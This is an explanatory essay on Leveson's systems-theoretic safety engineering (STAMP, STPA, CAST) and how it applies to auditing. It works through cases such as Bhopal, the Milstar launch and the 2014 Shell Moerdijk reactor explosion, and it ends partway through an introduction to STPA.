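# Systems-theoretic safety engineering as a basis for auditing complex socio-technical systems

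## Safety as a problem of control

Systems-theoretic safety engineering is an approach to preventing accidents that treats safety as a matter of controlling how a whole system behaves, whereas older methods concentrate on keeping the system's parts from breaking. It is mainly the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It deals with socio-technical systems, whose behaviour depends on people and organisations as well as on technology. Examples include a chemical plant, a town's water supply, and an airline together with the agency that regulates it.

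The underlying ideas are older than Leveson's work. Systems theory developed in the 1930s and 1940s, when Norbert Wiener in engineering and Ludwig von Bertalanffy in biology looked for ways to study things too complex to take apart and too organised to treat as statistical averages. In the 1950s, American missile builders founded a discipline called System Safety after many losses and near misses where subsystems met. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes how Leveson had grown discouraged by about 2000 because engineers' diligent safety analyses seemed to do little to prevent accidents. She attributed this to the analyses' underlying assumptions.

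### Accidents as chains of failures

In the older view, an accident is the last link in a chain of events, most of them component failures or human mistakes, each causing the next. In one of Leveson's examples, moisture corrodes a pressurised tank, the weakened metal bursts, and fragments fly out. Breaking any link prevents the harm, so engineers can coat the tank, thicken its walls, fit a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, or put up a mesh screen to catch the fragments.

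In probabilistic risk assessment, an analyst assigns a probability to each event in the chain and combines them. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a hundred demands. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in ten thousand demands (0.01 × 0.01). But if the same neglected maintenance causes both failures, they tend to occur together, and the true figure may be nearer one in a hundred.

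Leveson accepts that chains of events explain simple physical failures well, but she objects to using them elsewhere, partly because the analyst chooses where the chain starts. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed, taking the control cables with it, and the pilot landed only because he had taught himself to steer with the engines. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, traced the chain back only as far as the baggage handler who had closed the door, and worked on preventing handlers from forcing doors. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

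Investigators have just as much choice in how they explain the links between events. Before an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for that keystroke, including the pilot's haste, a chart that labelled the beacon differently from the computer, and the lack of any international standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the sequence, so the investigator's choice of explanation also determines who must change.

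Leveson's other main objection is that losses occur when nothing in the chain has failed. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The catalyst had just gone in, and the flow of cooling water was only starting to increase. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every part had met its specification, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

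Software makes such accidents more common. It does not wear out, and it almost always does what its developers wrote. Leveson's April 2026 restatement of the theory, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, attributes most software-related losses to the requirements. The developers built what they were asked to build, but it was unsafe in that plant or aircraft. Running spare copies of the software does not prevent these losses, because identical copies repeat the same unsafe behaviour. On one experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software, all the software problems found in flight testing came from the system that managed the redundancy.

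Part of this dispute is about what "failure" means. Leveson uses the word to mean that a component does not do what its specification requires. Someone who uses it more loosely could say that the reactor's *design* failed and add that failure to the chain as another link. Leveson would reply that this link names the problem without explaining it. Similarly, a box labelled "software fails" explains nothing in a fault tree, the branching diagram that engineers use to trace a loss back to its causes.

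### Constraints in place of failures

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which she set out in the 2004 paper and developed in the book. According to STAMP, losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. Component failures are still causes, as are design flaws, confused operators and bad management decisions, and the analyst must explain why the existing controls did not prevent them from leading to harm.

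The theory begins with the claim that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and has no meaning for a single part. An engineer can test a valve on its own to determine its reliability, which is the probability that it will meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. But the engineer cannot determine whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is attached to. Leveson gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but is safe to fire only in the desert.

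If safety is a property of the whole system, securing it means limiting how the parts behave together. Analysts therefore start with the losses that people want to prevent, such as deaths or a ruined mission. They then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions. For each hazard they write a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold if the system is to stay out of that state. For the English reactor, Leveson's constraint is that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, from which she derives the rule that the software must open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Engineers can use the theory to find the right constraint and still specify it badly. Leveson's own account of the accident suggests that this one needs tightening, because water was already flowing that day, but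 too slowly. A useful constraint would also specify how much water must flow.

Two methods are based on STAMP. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a step-by-step way to find hazards and their causes before a loss happens. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is a way to work out why a loss happened.

When STAMP appeared, Leveson called her evaluation of it informal. Her group had applied the model to a handful of accidents, including the shooting down of two US Army helicopters by American fighters over Iraq and the contamination of a Canadian town's water, and found more causal factors than the official reports had cited. That is encouraging, but the same people built and tested the model, and a longer list of causes is not necessarily more accurate. Unlike the older methods, STAMP does not produce a probability, because it defines risk by how well the controls can enforce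 the constraints. A regulator with money to fix only one of two plants would get a detailed account of each plant's weaknesses but no common scale for comparing them.

### One control loop

The basic unit of any STAMP analysis is a feedback loop, like the one in a thermostat. For example, a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off gas might have the constraint that the pressure must never exceed 10 bar.

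A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, which may be a computer or a person. The controller has a process model, which represents the vessel's current state and how that state can change. In a computer the process model consists of stored values, and in a person it is a mental model. The controller uses the process model and a set of rules to choose a control action, such as opening a vent. An actuator, here the motor on the vent valve, carries out the action. The pressure then falls in the controlled process, which is the vessel and its contents. The sensor measures the fall, and the new reading updates the process model.

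*STPA Introduction*, a tutorial by Leveson's collaborator John Thomas (2024), lists four conditions that such a loop must meet, taken from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, here to stay below 10 bar. It needs to be able to affect the process, so the vent must be large enough for the gas. It also needs a model of the process and a way to observe the process's actual state. When an accident happens, at least one of these conditions has not been met.

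Now suppose the gauge sticks at 6 bar while the real pressure climbs to 9.8. The rules are sound, and the heater and the vent both work. But in the process model, the vessel is well below its limit and the reaction is too slow, so the controller turns up the heat. This would be the right response if the model were accurate, but the added heat pushes the vessel past its limit. A better-trained operator or more carefully checked code would have done the same.

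The gauge in that example is broken, but a process model can be wrong even when every instrument works. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open in 1979, the wiring was set up to show operators the electrical signal sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position. A process model was also wrong in the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, this time without a human in the loop, as Thomas traces on a single diagram. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and shook, as the engineers expected. Sensors in the footpads registered the vibration and sent a brief signal, as specified. The software was built to treat that signal as a sign of landing, so its process model now showed the spacecraft on the ground, and it shut off the descent engines. The lander hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

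A process model may be wrong from the start because of how the software was designed or the operator was trained. It may also become wrong later because feedback is missing, false or late, or because the controller misreads it. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, for example, the steering software treated an error message as flight data. Delay matters even when feedback is accurate, because a valve takes time to move and a vessel takes time to respond. A controller meant to keep pressure below 10 bar must therefore act before the gauge reaches that limit.

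A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may not open the vent when the pressure is too high. It may open the vent when that is dangerous, for instance while people are working beside the outlet. It may open the vent too early or too late. Or it may close the vent before enough gas has escaped. Engineers call each of these an unsafe control action. Whether an action is unsafe always depends on the context, because the same command can be harmless an hour later.

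### Managers and regulators in the same diagram

The operator of the vessel is also part of a process that someone else controls. A plant manager issues procedures, sets staffing and can order a shutdown, and receives maintenance records and incident reports in return. Company executives control the manager in the same way, and a regulator controls the company. Together, these loops form a hierarchical control structure, a model of who or what controls whom, by which actions and with what feedback. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, both extending up to the legislature, with links between them. For example, an aircraft maker has to tell airlines how it assumed they would fly and maintain the aircraft, and has to hear from them when those assumptions are wrong.

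Leveson maps three management concepts onto the control loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, such as a manager who must ensure that the relief valves work. Authority consists of the control actions open to that manager, such as spending money on new valves or stopping production. Accountability depends at least partly on feedback, since nobody can hold a manager to a duty without some report of how they carried it out.

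Managers also rely on process models. Leveson points out that the manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well staff maintain the safety equipment, how well trained they are and whether they follow the safety rules. The chief executive needs a less detailed picture of many refineries. Incentives can make either picture wrong. When California's construction industry rewarded the workers who reported the fewest incidents, workers had a reason to keep quiet about small accidents and near misses. The industry seemed to managers to be growing safer, so they did not take the steps that accurate reports would have prompted.

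A company can exercise this kind of control by setting objectives, leaving people free to meet them in their own way, and checking the results. Control breaks down where its structure has gaps or overlaps. The French psychologist Jacques Leplat studied a steelworks where the signal showing transport workers the state of the blast furnace had stopped working. It stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. He also found that 67 per cent of the incidents that damaged equipment happened in areas where two groups worked on the same thing, although such areas made up a small share of the works.

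A much more expensive example is the loss of a Milstar military communications satellite in 1999, which Leveson analyses level by level. Someone had entered a wrong constant on the tape that loaded flight data into the launcher's upper stage, so the guidance software received a roll rate of zero or near zero while the stage was rolling. The software then sent the wrong commands, the stage tumbled and used up its thruster fuel, and the satellite ended up in an orbit too low to be useful.

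Several groups could have caught the error, and each had a gap where it thought another group had cover:

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Quality assurance at the prime contractor | Checked that reports carried the proper signatures |
| The contractor's test laboratory | Tested with a simulation file in place of the real flight values |
| The independent software checkers | Validated the constant in the design, not the one on the tape |
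| The launch site | Gave nobody the job of checking the tape once it was installed |

A week before launch, engineers at the site noticed that the roll values looked wrong. They had no formal channel for reporting an anomaly, so they reported it by voicemail and in an email to a supervisor who was on holiday. An investigator who followed only the chain of events would have found a typing error. One who also examined the control structure would have found that the organisation had many checks but no one was responsible for the mistyped number.

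### Drift

Control structures also change over time, mostly in ways that make the system less safe. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that people at work constantly adjust what they do to save effort and money, each within a small part of the system, and that under competitive pressure these adjustments move the whole organisation towards the edge of safe behaviour. The researcher David Woods described a "drift toward failure". This can happen without anyone making a reckless decision, because each step looks sensible to the person who takes it, and the lack of an accident afterwards makes the next step look sensible too.

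Leveson's main illustration is the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. In December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and the gas that escaped killed at least 2,000 people and injured about 200,000. The Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe. A worker had washed it out, and nobody had inserted the metal disk that should have backed up the leaking valves.

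The disk was one of many safeguards, and the others had been weakening for years. Demand for the chemical fell after 1981, and the company pressed the plant to cut its losses. Managers halved the maintenance and operating staff and abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the pipe washing. The operating manual required refrigeration to keep the chemical below 5°C. To save money, the plant switched the refrigeration off, stored the chemical at nearly 20°C, raised the threshold of the temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C to match, and stopped recording tank temperatures. The gas left the stack at 108 feet, but the water curtain meant to knock it down reached 50 feet at most. Sirens sounded 20 to 30 times a week for various reasons, so people could not tell when an alarm was real.

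Leveson concludes that if the worker had inserted the disk that day, something else would have set off a disaster. No one can test that claim directly, but a similar leak the year before, with much milder results, gives it some support. The dispute over sabotage also supports it, because even if Union Carbide's lawyers were right that someone had put the water in the tank deliberately, the refrigeration was still off and the water curtain still too low.

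She goes further and argues that drift is predictable, because people are responding to steady pressures and not moving at random. This claim calls for some caution because investigators study the plants that exploded, where in hindsight every cost cut looks like a step towards the explosion. Books rarely cover plants that made similar cuts and had no accident. Her practical advice, which does not depend on this claim, is that engineers should write down the assumptions on which a design's safety rests and look for leading indicators, which are signs, visible before any loss, that an assumption no longer holds. The makers of early heart pacemakers, for instance, assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly while a doctor adjusted the device. Once doctors began fitting pacemakers in children, the original hazard analysis needed to be redone, even though the device had not changed.

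### What an auditor looks for

People use several terms for checking safety loosely, and the pressure vessel helps to distinguish them. In an inspection, someone examines a particular thing at a particular time, such as when an inspector visits the plant and tests the relief valve. In certification, a recognised body formally declares that something meets set requirements, for example that the vessel complies with a design code. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The plant's operator usually has to make it. An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, so that others can rely on the conclusion. An auditor might take the plant's rule that staff test every relief valve each year and find out whether they do, who checks, and what happens when a valve fails the test. All four can contribute to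 assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a claim about a system or organisation is true.

Leveson is wary of safety assurance done late. Once a complex design is complete, changing it is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to hope the assessors find nothing serious, and the assessment tends to become an effort to show that the system is safe. She would rather have engineers derive the safety constraints at the start and check each design decision against them. Her objection is to late assurance and the incentives it creates, so someone outside the project still needs to review the design.

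STAMP gives that outsider a definite task. The auditor takes each safety constraint in turn and asks who is responsible for it, whether that person has the power to enforce it, and whether they receive the information needed to know when it is starting to fail. For example, a plant manager responsible for keeping the relief valves working may lack the authority to stop production, or may have that authority but never see the test results. Either problem is worth reporting even if every valve passes its test that day. The auditor then asks the same questions about whoever oversees the manager. Leveson insists that an audit cover the entire control structure, including senior management, and check whether the assumptions behind the design still hold.

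The Bhopal disaster shows what can happen when the control loop above an audit is open, so that nobody checks whether the findings were acted on. Two years before the disaster, a team from Union Carbide audited the plant and examined the right parts of it. The team reported leaking valves, faulty pressure gauges, pipe cleaning without the safety disks and a broken alarm on the flare tower, and it recommended a stronger water curtain. Accounts differ on whether the Indian subsidiary received all of the findings and on who had the duty to act on them. The plant's manager maintained that he had carried out every improvement, but nobody returned to check.

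Drawing the control structure also requires a judgement about where to stop. An analyst of Bhopal could stop at the plant, at Union Carbide's headquarters, or at the farming policies that led India to make the chemical, and Leveson mentions all three. This choice resembles the one she criticises in event chains, but it is easier to challenge because the diagram shows the boundary, and a reader can ask why, for example, the regulator is missing.

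Audits also fall short because of how auditors and staff behave. An outside firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and staff improve their practices before the auditors arrive and return to their old habits afterwards. Leveson proposes what she calls a participatory audit. Staff from the audited process help write the rules and sit on the team, experts from elsewhere in the organisation replace hired auditors, the team discusses problems on the spot, and nobody is punished for what it finds. People probably speak more freely under these terms, and the approach is a reasonable choice for an organisation that wants to learn about itself. But a regulator or a member of the public needs a conclusion that the audited organisation did not help to shape, which a team drawn from its own staff cannot easily provide.

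## The Shell Moerdijk explosion and responsibility from reactor to regulator

On the evening of 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the south of the Netherlands. Shell regularly audited the plant and three public authorities inspected it, and all of them considered its safety management good. The accident suits CAST, the STAMP method for analysing a loss, because the analyst has to explain both why the reactor exploded and why Shell and the authorities missed the danger.

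The Dutch Safety Board, a public body that investigates accidents without ruling on guilt, wrote the official report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2015). The Board did not use CAST, but Leveson applied it to the Board's findings in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, written for a European Union exercise in 2016 and 2017 that compared methods of accident analysis. Her only sources were the report, Shell's public website and her general knowledge of process plants.

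### The steps of CAST

Leveson proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Identify the hazards and the safety constraints. One hazard at Moerdijk was an explosion or fire, and the matching constraint was that the chemicals must stay under control at all times.
2. Draw the control structure as it stood when the loss happened.
3. List the events closest to the loss and write down the questions that each one raises.
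4. Examine the physical process for failures and for unsafe interactions between parts that worked, and ask why the safeguards did not help.
5. Move up the structure one controller at a time. For each, state its responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, and the beliefs and circumstances that explain them.
6. Look for problems that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication, a weak safety culture or gradual change.
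7. Recommend ways to strengthen the controls.

Most of the work is explaining why each controller behaved as they did. Leveson assumes that almost nobody does something they expect to cause an accident, so the analyst must find out why the action made sense at the time. She treats phrases such as "he could have" as signs of hindsight bias.

### From restart to explosion

The plant made ingredients for plastics. Two reactors in one part of it, Unit 4800, held pellets of a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. The pellets lose their effect after some years, so in late May 2014 Shell shut the plant down briefly to replace them. To restart the unit, the operators had to clear it of oxygen, flush it with a liquid called ethylbenzene, circulate clean ethylbenzene, heat it, and then treat the catalyst with hydrogen, a step they never reached.

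In these reactors, liquid trickled down over the pellets and carried heat away, so the pellets had to stay wet. That evening too little nitrogen, which helps spread the liquid, was flowing through the unit. In the last hour the flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor also fell almost to zero twice, and patches of pellets stayed dry.

According to the Board, the panel operator, who ran the unit from the control room, began circulating ethylbenzene at about 20:15 and heating it at 20:56. The temperature seemed to rise too slowly, so at about 21:30 the operator added more heat. At roughly 90°C, ethylbenzene began to react with barium chromate in the pellets, releasing heat. The liquid carried this heat away where the pellets were wet, but the dry patches grew hotter until, at about 180°C, the ethylbenzene also reacted with copper oxide and released gas. The heat from the reactions was now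 speeding them up, which engineers call a runaway.

At 22:16 the liquid rose too high in the vessel that separated liquid from gas after the second reactor. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off excess gas, so that flammable liquid could not reach it. The system worked as designed, but closing the outlet also trapped the gas. The operator had reopened the outlet after a similar closure earlier that evening but did not do so this time. Pressure rose slowly to 7.8 bar by 22:45, then exceeded the reactors' bursting pressure of at least 93 bar within about two minutes. The first pressure alarm sounded 23 seconds before the second reactor exploded. A separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and the blast and burning pellets injured two contractors working in a neighbouring unit.

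In her 2026 paper, Leveson sorts the causes of a loss into three levels. The lowest is what happened, which includes the events and mechanisms that led directly to the loss. The middle level is who and how, or the conditions that produced those events, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed a signal. The highest is why those conditions existed, and includes overconfidence, poor control of changes and failure to learn from incidents. She argues that the lowest-level causes are usually specific to one accident, while the highest-level causes recur across a company or an industry, so fixing the highest-level causes prevents the most harm. The chemistry of the dry pellets belongs to the lowest level, and the analyst has to work up through the control structure to find causes at the other two.

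### The reactor and its equipment

The physical equipment had to contain the reaction, show its state and release excess pressure. Leveson finds that none of it failed until the vessels burst. The relief valves were too small for such a fast rise in pressure because the designers had sized them for a fault in the hydrogen supply. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect a hot spot. The requirements to keep liquid out of the flare and to let gas reach it were both sensible, but they conflicted on the night of the explosion.

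Much of this stemmed from a belief that ethylbenzene was inert, meaning that it would not react with the catalyst. Shell had tested this in 1977 by heating ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst it then used, and nobody re-examined the question for more than 35 years. The company's first Moerdijk plant of this kind had kept its pellets submerged. The later trickle design was safer in one respect, because it worked at lower pressure and temperature, but it introduced the risk of dry pellets. The Board found that Shell had recognised this risk for normal production and for the hydrogen treatment, but not for the heating phase, when the reactors were supposed to contain nothing that could react.

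### The control room

The process control system was meant to help the operators keep temperatures, pressures and flows within safe limits, but its designers had configured it for normal production. During heating, the panel operator worked most of the controls by hand. Adjusting one flow disturbed the others, and the screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising. Leveson cites the software as an example of deliberate design features that made a reaction harder for people to control.

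The panel operator and the team leader were experienced staff, but Unit 4800 restarts with new catalyst only once every three or four years, and neither had done it before. Shell's safety report of 2000 had reserved start-ups for experienced operators. The work instructions were also poor. Operators had compiled them from the 2011 set, which came from the 2007 set, and had not used the designers' manual because they found it too intricate. The instructions lacked the designers' specified heating rate of 30°C an hour, and the operators and the process engineer agreed on 50°C. They also lacked the required nitrogen flow, after an effort to keep the instructions short.

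Some feedback did reach the control room. Alarms sounded throughout the shift, and the pressure difference across the catalyst in the second reactor, normally 20 to 50 millibar, swung between 100 and 200 for an hour and a half. But previous restarts had also been unsteady, so the operators took the fluctuations to be normal for a restart.

The Board concludes that the operators were wrong to let the process continue, since limits had been passed and they could have stopped it. Shell trained them every three years to stabilise, slow down or shut down any process that left its limits. Leveson regards their conduct as understandable, and her analysis is more useful on this point. Shell's policy allowed exceptions during start-ups if no danger could arise, and the instructions gave no critical limits for heating. An operator who shared Shell's belief about ethylbenzene therefore had little reason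 to stop. The Board partly agrees, since it also writes that Shell had put the operators in a position where they could not foresee the consequences of their decisions.

### Managers and the reviews they relied on

The plant's safety managers had to identify hazards and assess the risk of every change. Operations managers had to make sure they did, and assign qualified people to each job. Shell Projects & Technology, the corporate engineering arm, was responsible for the design and approved the work instructions. All three groups had procedures for these duties, but they thought that heating was harmless.

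The catalyst's history shows how that belief survived. Around 2000, Shell compared three possible catalysts and chose one called G22-2, but the tests focused on normal production and did not use ethylbenzene. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its production process, and the content of hexavalent chromium, a reactive form of the metal, rose from between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent by weight to as much as 5 per cent. The safety data sheet listed the new figure, but the manufacturer did not point it out because the change fell within the specification it had agreed with Shell. When Shell screened the new catalyst for risk in 2014, the staff assumed its properties were unchanged and ordered no laboratory tests.

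Shell's management of change procedure required a risk assessment of any change to equipment, materials or working methods before it took effect. The staff who screened the catalyst did assess it, but they began by assuming what they most needed to check. Nobody assessed the changes to the heating rate and nitrogen flow.

Broader safety studies passed over the heating phase too:

| Study | What it left out |
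|---|---|
| Design review, 1997 | The heating phase, which Shell considered low-risk |
| Safety report required by law, from 2000 | Any reactor explosion among its ten accident scenarios for the plant |
| Study of hazardous reactions, 2010–2011 | Conditions inside the reactor, and whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst |

These omissions reinforced one another. The Board found that after Unit 4800 dropped out of the documented risk analyses in 2001, people at Moerdijk came to see it as safer than other units. They took the lack of analysis as a sign that the unit posed few risks.

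In 1997 and 1998 Lloyd's Register, which was assessing the design, wrote to Shell about the possibility of a runaway reaction. Shell replied each time that a runaway could not occur in these reactors. A month after the plant first started up in 1999, staff caused a runaway by feeding in too much hydrogen too quickly. Shell added temperature safeguards but did not change its view that the reactors could not run away.

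A closer warning came in April 2010 from a Shell plant in Nanhai, China, which used the same process and type of catalyst. During heating, the reactor temperature passed 685°C, while the Moerdijk reactors were designed for 210°C. The Nanhai operators suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not test the operators' idea. The reactor survived partly because the pump failed, cutting off the ethylbenzene supply, and partly because somebody opened the gas outlet in time. It is unclear how much of this reached the people who analysed risks at Moerdijk, and Leveson asks whether they knew of the incident at all. Even a perfect system for sharing reports would have given them the wrong explanation, though the temperature alone should have raised doubts.

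Shell's managers had reassuring feedback of their own. Their main measure of process safety was the number of large leaks, which fell from 4.9 per hundred staff in 2011 to 2.7 in 2013. A falling leak count is weak evidence that an untested reaction is safe. Shell also reviewed each of about twenty central business processes every two years. A footnote in the Board's report says that in 2013 management of change and learning from incidents both scored green, and risk assessment was "working well". A year later, the Board's investigators found all three processes inadequate.

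An auditor who compared practice with the design documents would have found real faults, such as the missing heating rate. But some of the documents were wrong. The designers had calculated that the reactors needed 475 kilograms of nitrogen an hour to wet the pellets, and on the night of the explosion the flow was about 240. Shell later worked out that the true requirement was about 1,700, so an operator could have met the written standard and still supplied less than a third of the nitrogen needed. To catch such an error, somebody has to question the criteria as well as check compliance with them. Marion den Hollander, Shell's principal technical safety engineer, made a similar point in a talk reported by KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, when she said that design teams must let outsiders help review their experiments.

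### The inspectors

Dutch law made Shell responsible for preventing major accidents and required it to run a safety management system, the set of duties, procedures and checks through which a company controls its hazards. Three authorities had to judge whether that system was complete, suitable and in use, but they did not carry out their own risk analyses. This approach, called system-oriented supervision, makes sense when a company knows far more about its plant than inspectors could learn on visits. Shell Moerdijk's safety report ran to about 1,000 pages, and its management system contained some 350 procedures.

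The authorities used a formula to decide how much time to spend on each company. Of the 72 high-hazard companies in the province, Shell Moerdijk had the highest risk score. It also earned 38 of 42 points for the quality of its management system, which reduced the time required and so made inspectors less likely to find evidence that the rating was wrong. By 2011, the formula allotted 4.6 days of on-site inspection a year.

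In the five years before the explosion, the inspectors examined how Shell identified hazards only once, in 2011. They rated its practice "moderate" and did not return to check whether it had improved, because the rules required a follow-up only after a violation. In 2009 and 2010 they noticed that the plant's accident scenarios were deficient, but did not record a violation because Shell was about to revise its safety report. They also found repeated faults in how the site stored hazardous substances, particularly the catalyst. Shell corrected these at once each time, so the inspectors again recorded none. They came to regard Shell as a company that fixed whatever they found, which was accurate but gave them no information about hazards that neither side had found.

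All major-hazard inspections between 2009 and 2014 were announced in advance. Inspectors told the Board that surprise visits would gain them little, because a company cannot quickly change its management system. That reasoning holds for manuals and organisation charts, but much less for who is on shift and whether they are following the manual.

Leveson describes the inspectors as checking that the right procedures existed on paper and spot-checking their use. The Board describes them more favourably, as examining both the design of the system and how it worked. It judges that inspectors with so little time could not have been expected to find deep flaws that Shell itself had missed. That seems right about the chemistry, but Leveson points to failings that an inspector could have spotted without knowing any chemistry: the work instructions did not follow Shell's required format, changes had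 gone through without a risk assessment, and the operators assigned to the start-up had never done one. An inspector could have found all three by picking one dangerous job and comparing what people did with what Shell's rules required. The Board recommends something close to this when it urges inspectors to pay more attention to maintenance and start-ups, and to keep questioning companies with good reputations.

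### What CAST added and what it guessed

Leveson considers the Dutch report much better than most and agrees with its main conclusions. Her analysis goes further mainly because CAST requires the analyst to account for every controller. Her findings cover eleven parts of the structure, including the catalyst's manufacturer and the emergency services. An incident summary by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists four lessons about reaction data, management of change, operating procedures and control systems. These lessons are sound, but they don't explain why a company that already had a procedure for managing change did not follow it.

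The method also raises questions that Leveson could not answer from the report. Who assigned a start-up to people who had never done one, and did that person know of the rule? Did the designers know that operators would write the instructions? Why were contractors working beside a reactor during a restart? Different answers call for different remedies. A manager who did not know the rule needs better information, while one who knew it but had nobody else available needs more staff.

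She acknowledges that other parts of the analysis are guesswork. Her diagram of Shell's control structure "almost surely" differs from the real one. The Board wrote nothing about a corporate safety department, so she inferred what such a department should have done and recorded that it had not done so. She argues that the mismatch hardly matters, because somebody ought to have held each responsibility. This is reasonable if the aim is to find missing controls, but the analyst cannot tell whether someone neglected a duty or was never given it. An auditor would need to know the real structure before recommending a change to it.

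She also suspects that a software fault kept the gas outlet shut, because the Board could not explain why the system did not reset after its second alarm. But the Board's own narrative gives a simpler explanation, that the operator had to reopen the outlet by hand and did not. She has even less support for her suggestion that Shell cared mainly about compliance. She notes that the company's only survey of safety culture in four years covered 28 of more than 800 employees, but this shows only that Shell had hardly measured its culture.

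Other methods are also less effective when analysts work from a finished report. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018) warns in its summary of the exercise that STEP, which reconstructs the sequence of events, can leave questions about timing and cause unanswered when analysts apply it after the investigation.

### Blame and explanation

If the operators, managers, designers, supplier and inspectors all contributed for understandable reasons, it may seem that nobody is to blame. A related worry among some safety researchers is that searching for distant causes distracts from simple measures close to the accident. *Is de slingerbeweging te ver doorgeslagen* (Groeneweg and van Dijk, 2011) takes up the psychologist James Reason's remark that the pendulum "may have swung too far" towards distant causes. Van Dijk worked for Shell, and the article is about preventing accidents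 with a short list of life-saving rules.

The Moerdijk explosion gives little support for relying on such rules. Shell already had a clear rule to stop when a process leaves its limits, but it did not work because nobody had told the operators which limits mattered.

Leveson answers the worry about accountability by saying that blame is a matter for the courts, while engineers and managers need to know why something happened. Punishing an operator leaves the faulty instructions in place for the next one, and people who fear punishment tell investigators less. The Dutch authorities similarly separated the two tasks, with the Board looking for causes while prosecutors ran a criminal investigation. The prosecutor asked for the maximum fine for the explosion and said it was "pure luck" that no major disaster had followed (DutchNews.nl, 2019). In June 2019 a court in Den Bosch fined Shell €2.5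 million (Meijer, 2019, *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine*) for breaking the Working Conditions Act and the Environmental Management Act (NL Times, 2019, *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion*).

A wide explanation did not prevent a court from holding the company liable. It may even help, since a list of who was responsible for what is a good starting point for asking who fell short. The objection still has some force inside the company, though. In Leveson's final diagram, nearly every link in the control structure is flawed, and she recommends a comprehensive redesign of Shell's safety management without ranking the repairs. A manager could use such a diagram to avoid responsibility. Leveson also explains the operators' behaviour by their circumstances, but is less charitable to the plant's safety managers, whom she accuses of going through the motions with little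 evidence about the pressures they faced.

The fine also covered a second incident. Between November 2015 and January 2016, more than 27 tonnes of ethylene oxide, a very hazardous gas, leaked unnoticed from the Moerdijk site, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Emission of ethylene oxide at Shell Moerdijk*. The leak began less than eighteen months after the explosion and involved a different substance. Based on Leveson's three levels, we would expect this pattern if Shell had fixed the problems with the reactor but not those in its management, although two incidents at one site are too few to confirm this.

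## A fertiliser plant analysed by two methods

Leveson's study of Moerdijk started from an explosion and worked backwards. Engineers use STPA, the other method built on STAMP, to look for the same kinds of cause before a loss, preferably while the design is still cheap to change. Leveson argues that STPA finds causes older methods miss. Her best evidence from the process industry is a comparison at a fertiliser plant where hydrogen caught fire. An experienced team had earlier studied the design by the industry's usual method and missed one of the causes.

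The usual method is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which the industry has used for about 60 years. As the consultancy Primatech describes it, a team divides the plant into sections such as pipes and vessels. For each section, the team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with what the designers intended for flow, temperature, pressure and so on. For "no flow", the team brainstorms what could stop the flow, what would happen next, and which safeguards would help. Leveson calls HAZOP very powerful because it covers more than broken parts. But every question starts from a deviation from the intended design, so a team can overlook a hazard that the design already contains.

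### The four steps of STPA

The standard guide to STPA is a free handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Like any analysis based on STAMP, STPA starts by listing the losses, hazards and safety constraints. Leveson and Thomas help beginners tell what counts as a hazard. "Brake failure" does not count because it describes a part rather than the whole system, and "aircraft in flight" does not because aircraft are meant to fly. They advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

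Many safety constraints require that a hazard not occur, for example that aircraft keep a minimum distance apart. Others specify what must happen if it occurs anyway, for example that someone must notice when aircraft are too close and prevent a collision.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The analysts give each controller its responsibilities, work out what information it needs to meet them, and check whether any feedback supplies that information. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brake computer must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs to detect a skid, which it can do from the wheel speeds. If the design does not give it the wheel speeds, the analysts have found a flaw before the third step. They can begin with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process, so they do not have to wait for detailed drawings.

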